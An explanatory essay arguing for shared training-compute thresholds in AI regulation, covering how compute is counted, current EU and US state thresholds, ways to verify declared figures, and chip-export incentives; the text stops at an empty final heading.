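# The Case for Training-Compute Thresholds as an International Filter for AI Regulation

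## What a compute threshold is for

A training-compute threshold is a legal line that sorts AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers of models above the line have extra obligations to the state, such as giving notice, running safety tests or reporting on security. The United States set a threshold in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office, and the European Union set a lower one in its AI Act of 2024. Most of the case for thresholds comes from two papers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend them as a first filter for regulators. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Neither paper proposes that states share a single threshold, so an argument for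 one has to combine the two papers and add some premises.

### From compute to risk

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (a sum or product of two numbers with decimals). Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Ten thousand such chips would need about a year at full speed to reach 10^26 FLOP, the revoked American threshold, and real training runs fall well short of full speed.

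Most of those operations go into pre-training, the first large run on general data. At this stage, a language model predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the predictions more accurate. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, until it becomes a usable system. Heim and Koessler would count only the operations used in pre-training.

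Loss is the amount of error in a model's guesses. For a given design and training method, it falls smoothly as compute grows, along curves called scaling laws. These tend to follow a power law, L = a × C^(−b), where L is loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants fitted to data. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by the same percentage, which is about 11% if b is 0.05. Developers have invested heavily in the expectation that these curves will hold. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

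Regulators care about harm rather than loss itself. Heim and Koessler connect compute to harm in three steps: compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

Training compute predicts loss more reliably than loss predicts capability. On some tasks, models got worse with scale before they improved, and on others, ability seemed to appear all at once. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. They may well be right, but that doesn't help a regulator much, because the outcomes that matter are often all-or-nothing too, such as whether a car crashes.

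Capability is even more loosely linked to risk than compute is to capability. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether the model helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with failures. More capable models are used more widely, so their failures do more harm, but they may also fail less often. Heim and Koessler know of no data that would show which effect is larger.

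Three imperfect links connect training compute to risk, and each one weakens the overall correlation. If each link were a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two would correlate at only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk in this sense, and their whole design starts from that limitation.

### A filter with light duties

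Heim and Koessler ask lawmakers to answer five questions together: which risks the law should counter, which models could pose them, which metric picks out those models, at what value of the metric concern begins, and what the law should require above that value. Their own answers are large-scale harm to society, advanced general-purpose models, training compute, a threshold such as 10^26 operations, and duties of reporting, testing and risk assessment. The answers depend on one another, since a metric that is a poor basis for banning a model may be a good basis for requiring its developer to answer questions.

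They credit training compute with six useful features, and only one of the six, that it tracks risk, concerns danger at all. The others concern whether an official could run the system:

- Compute is easy to measure. It is a single number, which a developer can work out from the model's specifications or from records of chip use.
- It is hard to circumvent. With the design and training method held fixed, a developer who trims compute to duck the line ends up with a weaker model. A developer who wants to duck a benchmark can simply arrange to score badly. (Better training methods do lower the compute a given capability needs, which Heim and Koessler class as progress, not evasion.)
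- Developers know the figure before training, because nobody books tens of thousands of chips without a plan. The law can therefore ask for security during the run, when thieves may already want the model.
- It is externally verifiable. A compute provider, the company renting out the chips, can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.
- It tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high enough line spares universities and small firms.

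Rival metrics tend to do better on danger and worse on the rest. Heim and Koessler offer a first-pass ranking, which rests on their judgement and not on measurement:

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
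| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Heim and Koessler conclude from this trade-off that a crude metric should trigger light, provisional duties, and that more burdensome or final duties should wait for a better metric. Stricter duties also call for a higher threshold, so that they fall on fewer developers. A compute threshold then serves to show regulators which powerful models are coming and to make companies spend money on understanding them. They would also let it trigger a few precautions, provided the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

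The result is a two-stage system. Regulators first use training compute to select the models that deserve a closer look. They then use capability evaluations, which test what a trained model can do, including anything dangerous, to decide what safeguards the developer must adopt. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from late 2024, argues that without the first stage, regulators concerned about dangerous capabilities would have to require expensive tests on every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. Combining the two stages has wide support. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats the threshold as a trigger for scrutiny, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern models while they are running, reports that even commentators sympathetic to thresholds also want capability evaluations and monitoring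 after release.

The second stage, though, can correct the filter's mistake only when a harmless model exceeds the threshold. Its developer then loses some time and money running tests and showing the results. Nobody tests a dangerous model that stays below the threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that compute should govern only a small part of AI law, since rules on hiring software, privacy, copyright and liability apply regardless of how much compute was used. That is a fair reply for the harms those rules cover, but a weaker one for a small model that helps someone build a weapon. Transformer concedes that universal testing might catch some dangerous models the filter would miss, but judges that this would not justify thousands of wasted evaluations. Whether that judgement is right depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold.

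Regulators in other fields also use measurable thresholds to decide what to examine closely. The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, requires any platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks it creates. Officials can check a user count, and a high count means that any harm would reach many people, though it doesn't show that the platform does harm. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency begins ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a fuller study only if it does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a single cutoff, so a useful threshold is a compromise between what ought to draw scrutiny and what officials can measure.

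### Why compute and not data or algorithms

Heim and Koessler explain why a regulator would want to know a model's compute. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of the hardware that could let a state act on that information.

AI chips are detectable, at least in bulk. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters are hard to hide. The chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and two users can't run the same capacity at once. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Their supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips and depends on machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces.

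Data and algorithms are harder to control than compute. Once somebody publishes a dataset or a training method, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original achieves little. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Skilled people are the other main input, but officials can't measure talent well, and they can't control it without violating civil liberties. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and don't rate any other input "high" on even one.

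A state has reason to act before a model exists, because a regulator who waits for deployment may not find every copy. Running one copy of a finished model takes little hardware, and thieves can copy the model's files. Frontier training happens in far fewer places.

The hardware count and the model count are different quantities. A state may know that a company owns 50,000 chips but not whether it used them to train one very large model or to answer customers' questions. The two papers' approaches can be combined only if someone can link a stock of chips to a particular training run.

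Sastry and colleagues are also more tentative than people who cite them sometimes suggest. They survey options without prescribing any, and warn that control over compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power. Heim, Anderljung and two more of the paper's nineteen authors summarized it in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. They say that several of the nineteen worked at OpenAI, that suspicion of bias is healthy, and that no author necessarily endorses every claim.

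### The step to a shared line

Heim and Koessler write mainly about domestic law. They say outside checks on compute could support "verifiable commitments across companies and even states", and they suggest in a footnote that the EU count "operations" of any type, as the American order did, so that EU and US regulators can work together. Their conclusion leaves open what a regulator should do about companies outside its territory.

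Sastry and colleagues argue that knowing where compute is located would help states negotiate agreements and check compliance. They sketch an international registry of AI chips and compare chips with uranium, whose movements inspectors already track. But this discussion is about hardware, and they don't propose a common threshold for models. They list "regulatory flight", the movement of activity to less regulated countries, as a question for future research.

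Later work comes closer to joining the pieces. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national rules that begin at a compute line with an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, and suggests that countries might have to take part in order to buy the latest chips. Set out in full, the argument for a shared line runs roughly as follows:

1. Some general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and the harm could cross borders. (Both papers make the first claim. Sastry and colleagues supply the second, with the examples of pathogen designs and computer viruses.)
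2. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore riskier, though the relationship is crude. (Heim and Koessler.)
3. Developers can calculate training compute in advance, and outsiders can check it without learning trade secrets. (Heim and Koessler, who present the confidential check partly as an ideal.)
4. States can find, count and withhold the hardware that large training runs need. (Sastry and colleagues.)
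5. A crude measure is good enough when it triggers only light duties and a closer look. (Heim and Koessler.)
6. If countries draw different lines, developers will move or rearrange their training to fall under the laxest. (An extension. Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility only as a question.)
7. One shared line would reduce that incentive, and the gain would outweigh the cost of agreeing on it and keeping it current. (An extension.)
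8. States should therefore adopt a common compute threshold as their initial filter. (The conclusion, which neither paper draws.)

Premise 6 is plausible but has little evidence behind it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that customers can rent compute from anywhere, so data centres and providers could relocate to places with lighter rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports the worry that the United Kingdom's market is small enough for companies to leave it. Both warn about what firms might do, but neither documents a firm doing it. The main counterargument is that a law can apply to the sale of a model instead of the place of training, as the EU's does. A developer then gains nothing by moving its data centre unless it also gives up the customers. A market as large as the EU can rely on this, but a smaller one such as the United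 Kingdom has less leverage over developers, which strengthens its case for a common threshold.

A common threshold can't by itself close the gap in Premise 7, because companies move to avoid the duties that apply above the threshold. If two countries both set it at 10^26 FLOP, but one requires months of outside testing and the other a short letter, companies have almost as much incentive to move as before. A shared threshold would still give regulators in both countries the same list of models to examine, and let each use the other's compute count. To remove the incentive to move, the countries would also have to make their duties more similar, and the two papers offer little on that beyond advice to keep the duties light.

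## Counting the compute and setting a common line

Two countries that want a shared threshold first have to agree on how to count compute. Heim and Koessler present training compute as easy to measure, and they are right for a simple training run. Deciding which operations to include in the total is harder, and current laws differ on this.

### Two ways to count

The design-based formula starts from the model's specifications:

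C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which comes to 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4N, so each token costs about 6N.

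The chip-based formula is

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put utilisation in language-model training at between 20% and 60%.

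Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta disclosed so much about it. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, they would take about 68 days to perform the same number of operations:

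16,384 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (68 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results match because the 68 days come from the first calculation. An independent check would need Meta's own records of time and utilisation. But an inspector who knew only that these chips had run for 68 days could still put the total between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.7 × 10^25, using the usual range of utilisation. Even at 100% utilisation, which nobody achieves, the total would be 9.5 × 10^25. The model is therefore above the EU's line of 10^25 and below California's 10^26 on any plausible assumption about utilisation.

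Each formula has common sources of error. The design-based one leaves out the computation needed to relate each word to the others in a long text. When Erben and colleagues included it for Llama 3.1 405B, they got 4.06 × 10^25 operations, only about 6% more than without it. The error can be larger for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, using all 600 billion in the formula overstates its compute fifteenfold. With the chip-based formula, the usual error is in numerical precision. Chips typically work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the peak speed has to match the format the developer used.

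Across 23 models with enough public information to try both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both figures and comparing the geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. The European Commission (2025) lets developers choose a method and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30% in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could therefore have used slightly more than 10^25 without breaking the guidelines. An error of that size matters for a model close to the threshold, but it can't hide a tenfold difference. Compute can be measured well enough for a crude filter, provided everyone counts the same operations.

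### What belongs in the total

Heim and Koessler had three reasons for counting only pre-training compute. Scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute, but researchers had no comparable evidence for pre-training and fine-tuning combined. Developers and their customers fine-tune models repeatedly, so recounting compute for every version would be a burden. Fine-tuning also used little compute, usually around 1% of the pre-training amount by their estimate, and they knew of no case above about 14% except a small robotics model.

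They cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They propose leaving post-training operations out of the count and allowing for those gains when choosing the threshold, perhaps with a tenfold safety margin.

The argument that post-training is too small to count has become weaker. Erben and colleagues, with Heim as a co-author, estimate that fine-tuning added only about 1% for Llama 3.1 405B. But they report that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, and say they would not have predicted this a year earlier. The share rose because developers now use extensive reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. At 20%, counting only pre-training misses a fifth of the compute, which is still within the Commission's margin of error. If the two stages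 were equal, it would miss half. A model with 6 × 10^25 operations in each stage would then be below a 10^26 threshold under Heim and Koessler's rule and above it under California's. When Erben and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek was the only developer of leading reasoning models that had published such details, so outsiders can't say how typical its 20% was.

Reinforcement learning also makes the design-based formula less reliable. A model learns from its own attempts at a task, and producing an attempt can take far more compute than learning from it. In the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing itself, searching for each practice move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on the result took only about 10^11. Applying the formula only to the moves it learned from would miss nearly all the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the practice games,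 because they depended on the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training another program. Records of chip use include both kinds of work automatically, which is partly why Erben and colleagues prefer them for regulation.

The EU's AI Act uses "cumulative" compute, which its preamble says should include pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training material produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples and keeps the best ten must count the operations for all 100. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer counts none of those operations, because nobody could reliably tell such data from other public text.

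California's law is much less detailed. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, has one sentence on the subject. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The four approaches compare as follows:

| Operations spent on | Heim and Koessler | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California |
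|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Leave out | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Leave out | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse it | Not specified |
| Experiments that the developer abandons | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out | Not specified |
| Training a separate model that teaches or grades this one | Leave out | Leave out | Usually leave out | Not specified |

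Counting rules can differ much more for combinations of finished models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component, or 10^25 operations, because joining models mostly reuses abilities they already have. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute. The Commission's guidelines would add up the compute behind all the weights that went into the model, for a total of 10^26. The difference between the two totals is as large as the gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

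Another company may also train a finished model further. In the EU, further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model throughout its life, so a model can cross the line after release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that any other company that modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 4 × 10^25, the second company passes the EU's one-third mark and takes on duties there. In California, the finished model has a total of 1.3 × 10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26 itself, so on the most natural reading nobody is a frontier developer of that model.

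### The thresholds in law

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but the developer can contest this. The figure was still 10^25 in September 2026. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. In the same notice, it may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the guidelines advise it to supply benchmark results or forecasts. The resulting duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. If the Commission accepts the developer's argument, they end when it informs the developer.

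The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This lets the EU catch a risky model that the compute filter misses, but only if someone notices the model first.

Developers of models above the EU's line must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover and order them to withdraw a model, according to its AI Act Service Desk (2026). Meta has until August 2027 to comply for Llama 3.1 405B because that model was on the market before August 2025.

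The revoked American order set a higher line and imposed lighter duties. Companies had to tell the government about planned or current training above 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the model, and share the results of safety tests. The order did not require the tests, although a company with no results to share would have looked irresponsible. The order also set a lower line of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

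Three American states have since adopted the 10^26 threshold, and each adds a test of company size. In California, every developer above the compute line must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

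New York first planned to combine a threshold of 10^26 operations with a second test, more than $100 million in compute costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California's definition instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's financial regulator will write and enforce detailed rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois uses the same compute and revenue figures but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

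South Korea also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The government set it by decree under the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of systems above the line must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and maintain a process for handling safety incidents.

| Law | Compute line | Company-size test | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
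|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | None | Notify, report on security, share test results | Revoked |
| California | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the fuller duties | Publish model information and report incidents; large firms also publish a safety framework and risk assessments | In force |
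| New York | 10^26 | As in California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10^26 | As in California | Similar to California, plus annual audits of large firms | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| South Korea | 10^26 | None for the compute line | Assess and reduce risks, handle incidents | In force |

The revenue test spares small companies some paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company's model can do. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model as powerful as a large company's and have to give California much less information. Heim and Koessler expected a compute threshold to spare small firms by itself, but the states evidently thought they needed a second test. A country that adopted the 10^26 threshold without the revenue test would place the fuller duties on more developers than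 the American states do.

### Above, at or below the frontier

Choosing a threshold also means choosing which models regulators should examine. Heim and Koessler describe three positions a threshold could take relative to the frontier (the most compute-intensive models at a given time) and give mid-2024 figures for each.

A threshold above the frontier, which at the time meant 10^26 to 10^27 operations, applies only to models larger than any yet built. The revoked American order set its threshold there. Such models are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before, and regulators would learn about them early. Few companies would have to do anything. The drawback is that existing models might already be dangerous.

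With a threshold at the frontier, which was then 10^25 to 10^26, regulators can examine the leading models already in use. Some developers have tested such models and reported no dangerous capabilities, but a government may want to check those reports and make sure that less careful companies test too. The EU set its threshold at the frontier, and it defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models at the time.

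A threshold below the frontier (10^24 to 10^25 FLOP at the time) gives the largest margin of safety. It makes sense if regulators doubt that anyone fully understands existing models, or if society is adapting too slowly to them. But it also covers many models that will prove harmless, which burdens their developers and the officials who must read the reports.

The EU and California have reversed Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. The EU requires evaluation and risk reduction at its lower threshold, while California, with a higher threshold, mostly requires larger developers to publish what they are doing. The EU's rebuttal procedure softens the mismatch, but only for developers that go through it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. As of April 2026,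 the Commission had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

A fixed threshold's position relative to the frontier changes quickly. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, as Erben and colleagues report, they close a tenfold gap in about a year and a half. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024. By 2026 a handful of models exceeded it, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027. The American threshold was once above the frontier and is now at it. Two governments could therefore agree on 10^26 for different reasons, one to get early warning of new models and the other to supervise the leading ones, and find within two years that only one of them still wants it.

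### Three degrees of harmonization

Governments can harmonize their counting methods, their numbers or their duties, and each is harder to agree on than the one before.

A common counting method lets every country keep its own threshold. Meta could report 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B once, with a statement of what the figure includes, and EU and California regulators could each compare it with their own threshold. The countries would have to settle how to treat synthetic data, merged models and training by later developers, and agree on a margin of error. The Commission's guidelines already cover most of this and would make a reasonable first draft. The method would save work and make figures comparable even if the countries agreed on nothing else.

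Regulators that share a threshold will identify the same models only if they also count compute the same way. South Korea and the three American states have already adopted 10^26 without a treaty. If the EU joined them, models such as Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, although the Commission could still designate them individually. If the others moved to 10^25 instead, they would have to examine many more models, and their existing laws would impose duties on developers that their legislatures meant to leave alone.

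Common duties would do the most to keep companies from relocating, but the American states show that duties are hard to keep aligned, even when governments copy one another's definitions. An incident report may be due within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, and only Illinois requires an audit.

California's law allows state officials to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. As a compromise, countries could recognize one another's rules in the same way and keep their own statutes. This would work well for notices and incident reports, which differ mainly in their deadlines. It would work less well where one government requires something that another doesn't. For example, Illinois could hardly accept a Californian filing in place of an audit that California doesn't require.

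## Checking and enforcing the line across borders

California's frontier law imposes several duties on a developer that reports 1.1 × 10^26 operations and none on one that reports 9 × 10^25. Developers near the threshold have a reason to report a low figure, and if countries shared a threshold, regulators in one would depend on figures from companies in another. Heim and Koessler reply that outsiders can verify compute, and Sastry and colleagues add that states can withhold chips from rule-breakers. Both claims are partly true today, and more so for a threshold of 10^26 than for a lower one.

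### Who could check a declared figure

For now, regulators mostly rely on developers to report their own compute. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and the United Kingdom's voluntary testing scheme all depend on self-reported figures. None had an independent technical means of confirming that a figure was accurate or that a company had disclosed all its large training runs. The European Commission can demand documents and fine a developer for misleading answers, but the threat of a fine deters false reporting only if someone might detect it.

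| Who checks | What the check would show | What it would miss | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every operation and its purpose | Nothing, but the developer gains from a low figure | Basis of current laws |
| Compute provider | Chip types, hours, networking and power for each customer | Chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere | Records exist for billing |
| Chip registry | Who holds how many chips, and where | What the owners do with them | Proposed |
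| International inspectors | The chips, the site and its logs | Sites they don't know about or can't enter | Proposed |
| Meters built into chips | Operations each chip performed | Chips made without them | Needs years of development |

Compute providers are the most promising outside check because their billing records already show how many chips each customer used and for how long. The chip-based formula converts those figures into a range for total training compute. Egan and Heim, whom Ansari cites, suggest that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

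Checking compute against a cloud provider's billing records works well for a start-up that rents everything from one provider, but badly for Google or Meta, which own huge numbers of chips and so act as their own providers. Billing records also don't separate operations that the Commission would count, such as generating private synthetic data, from those it wouldn't, such as abandoned experiments, so telling them apart often requires the developer's own logs.

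A chip registry would give an upper bound on a company's training compute. A company with 3,000 H100 chips running at full speed could perform about 9.4 × 10^25 operations in a year of 16-bit training. A regulator could conclude from the registry alone that the company hadn't crossed 10^26 that year, provided it hadn't rented more chips. The regulator couldn't tell from the registry whether the company had crossed 10^25.

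Other checks monitor what chips are doing. Researchers have built programs that recognise AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari points out that this result is from cooperative settings, and that nobody has systematically tested such programs against users who disguise their work. Electricity meters alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

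Counting operations on the chip itself would be more direct. H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to stop an owner from falsifying the count. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop proper meters, and another four years to get them into enough chips. The paper also argues that a meter, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, would only need to reveal tampering, not make it impossible.

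Inspectors could combine several of these checks, but governments are slow to let them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, agreed its model terms for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield recounts both episodes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and suggests that data-centre inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, and only for signs of tampering.

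### Why a lower line is harder to police

All these checks begin with chips that somebody knows about. How easily outsiders could find an undeclared training run depends on how many chips it needs, and so on where the line is. If a developer trains for 90 days on H100 chips at 40% utilisation, reaching 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 32,500 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a data centre needs roughly 10,000 H100 chips, drawing about 10 megawatts, before satellites can reliably find it. A site of that size needs cooling towers or other large water-cooled equipment, which stands out on a fairly small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

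| Line | H100 chips for a 90-day run | Approximate power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 33 MW | Usually, if nobody hides it |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 3 MW | Not reliably |
| 10^24 | 325 | 0.3 MW | Very unlikely |

A lower threshold also means more places to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

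The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single open study, in which an image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. The chip counts assume a 90-day run, but a developer willing to train for about ten months could reach 10^26 operations with 10,000 chips. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. If they matched the H100, a million chips could perform 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, though someone would first have to bring them together.

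Hidden training runs are less of a problem for a filter than they sound, because the companies that regulators most want to hear from sell their models openly and publicise their data centres. The EU can apply a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations because it mostly asks known companies for figures rather than searching for unknown ones. Searching matters if the threshold is also meant to catch developers or governments that train models in secret.

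### Three ways out of a national law

A company can also avoid a national law legally by training its model abroad, but a law that applies to sales will still bind it. If the company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in a country with no AI law and then sells it in Germany, for example, it must comply with the EU's AI Act. A shared line would save some paperwork in such cases, but the EU can already regulate the company because it sells there.

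Now suppose the company trains a model in France and sells it only outside the EU. The Act's duties for models then don't apply. The company faces the same filter only if the buyers' countries have adopted the shared line and apply it to sales. Otherwise no filter applies, and harm from the model may still reach the EU.

The hardest case is a model that a company never sells. The company might use it to write its own software or speed up its AI research. Sastry and colleagues warn that such internal use can create severe risks, perhaps even greater than those from a model that is sold, because a model inside the company can more easily reach private code and its own files. A rule that applies only to sales wouldn't cover this model. The preamble to the EU's Act exempts models used purely for internal processes, so long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others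 and don't affect people's rights. California requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, but if only one state or country regulates training, the company has a reason to train elsewhere.

A shared compute threshold would be most useful for regulating models that companies never release, but only if countries apply it to training on their territory as well as to sales. A treaty that copied the EU's market rule would not cover those models.

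### Chips in exchange for oversight

A country that hosts lightly regulated data centres earns money from them, so it needs a reason to join. Belfield proposes access to chips as the incentive. An international agency would set common safeguards and check that each country's regulation of frontier AI met them. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", member states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency hadn't found compliant. A country could regain access by meeting the safeguards.

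The model for enforcement is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't accept the IAEA's safeguards. Belfield argues that chips suit this approach better than nuclear goods in some ways. Each type of nuclear equipment on the export-control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three companies. A country also can't escape the restrictions by stockpiling chips, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Countries with their own AI laws would also be reluctant to supply chips to a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, that undercut them.

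In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tied export controls to a compute line in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for close allies. It did not cover models whose weights anyone could download. It also limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. In May 2025, just before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

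The Diffusion Rule showed that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations can be written into export law. It offers little evidence about Belfield's bargain, because the United States set the terms alone, and a country's access depended more on its relations with the United States than on how it regulated AI. The rule also used the threshold to control where finished models could be sent, which is a more demanding use than selecting models for further scrutiny.

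Supplier states can also exclude buyers most easily before a chip leaves the seller, because refusing a shipment is easier than recovering one. After that, Ansari notes, export controls rely on officials being able to confirm who is using the chip, spot resale through third countries and prevent restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls themselves don't provide any of these abilities.

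### Lines that forbid training

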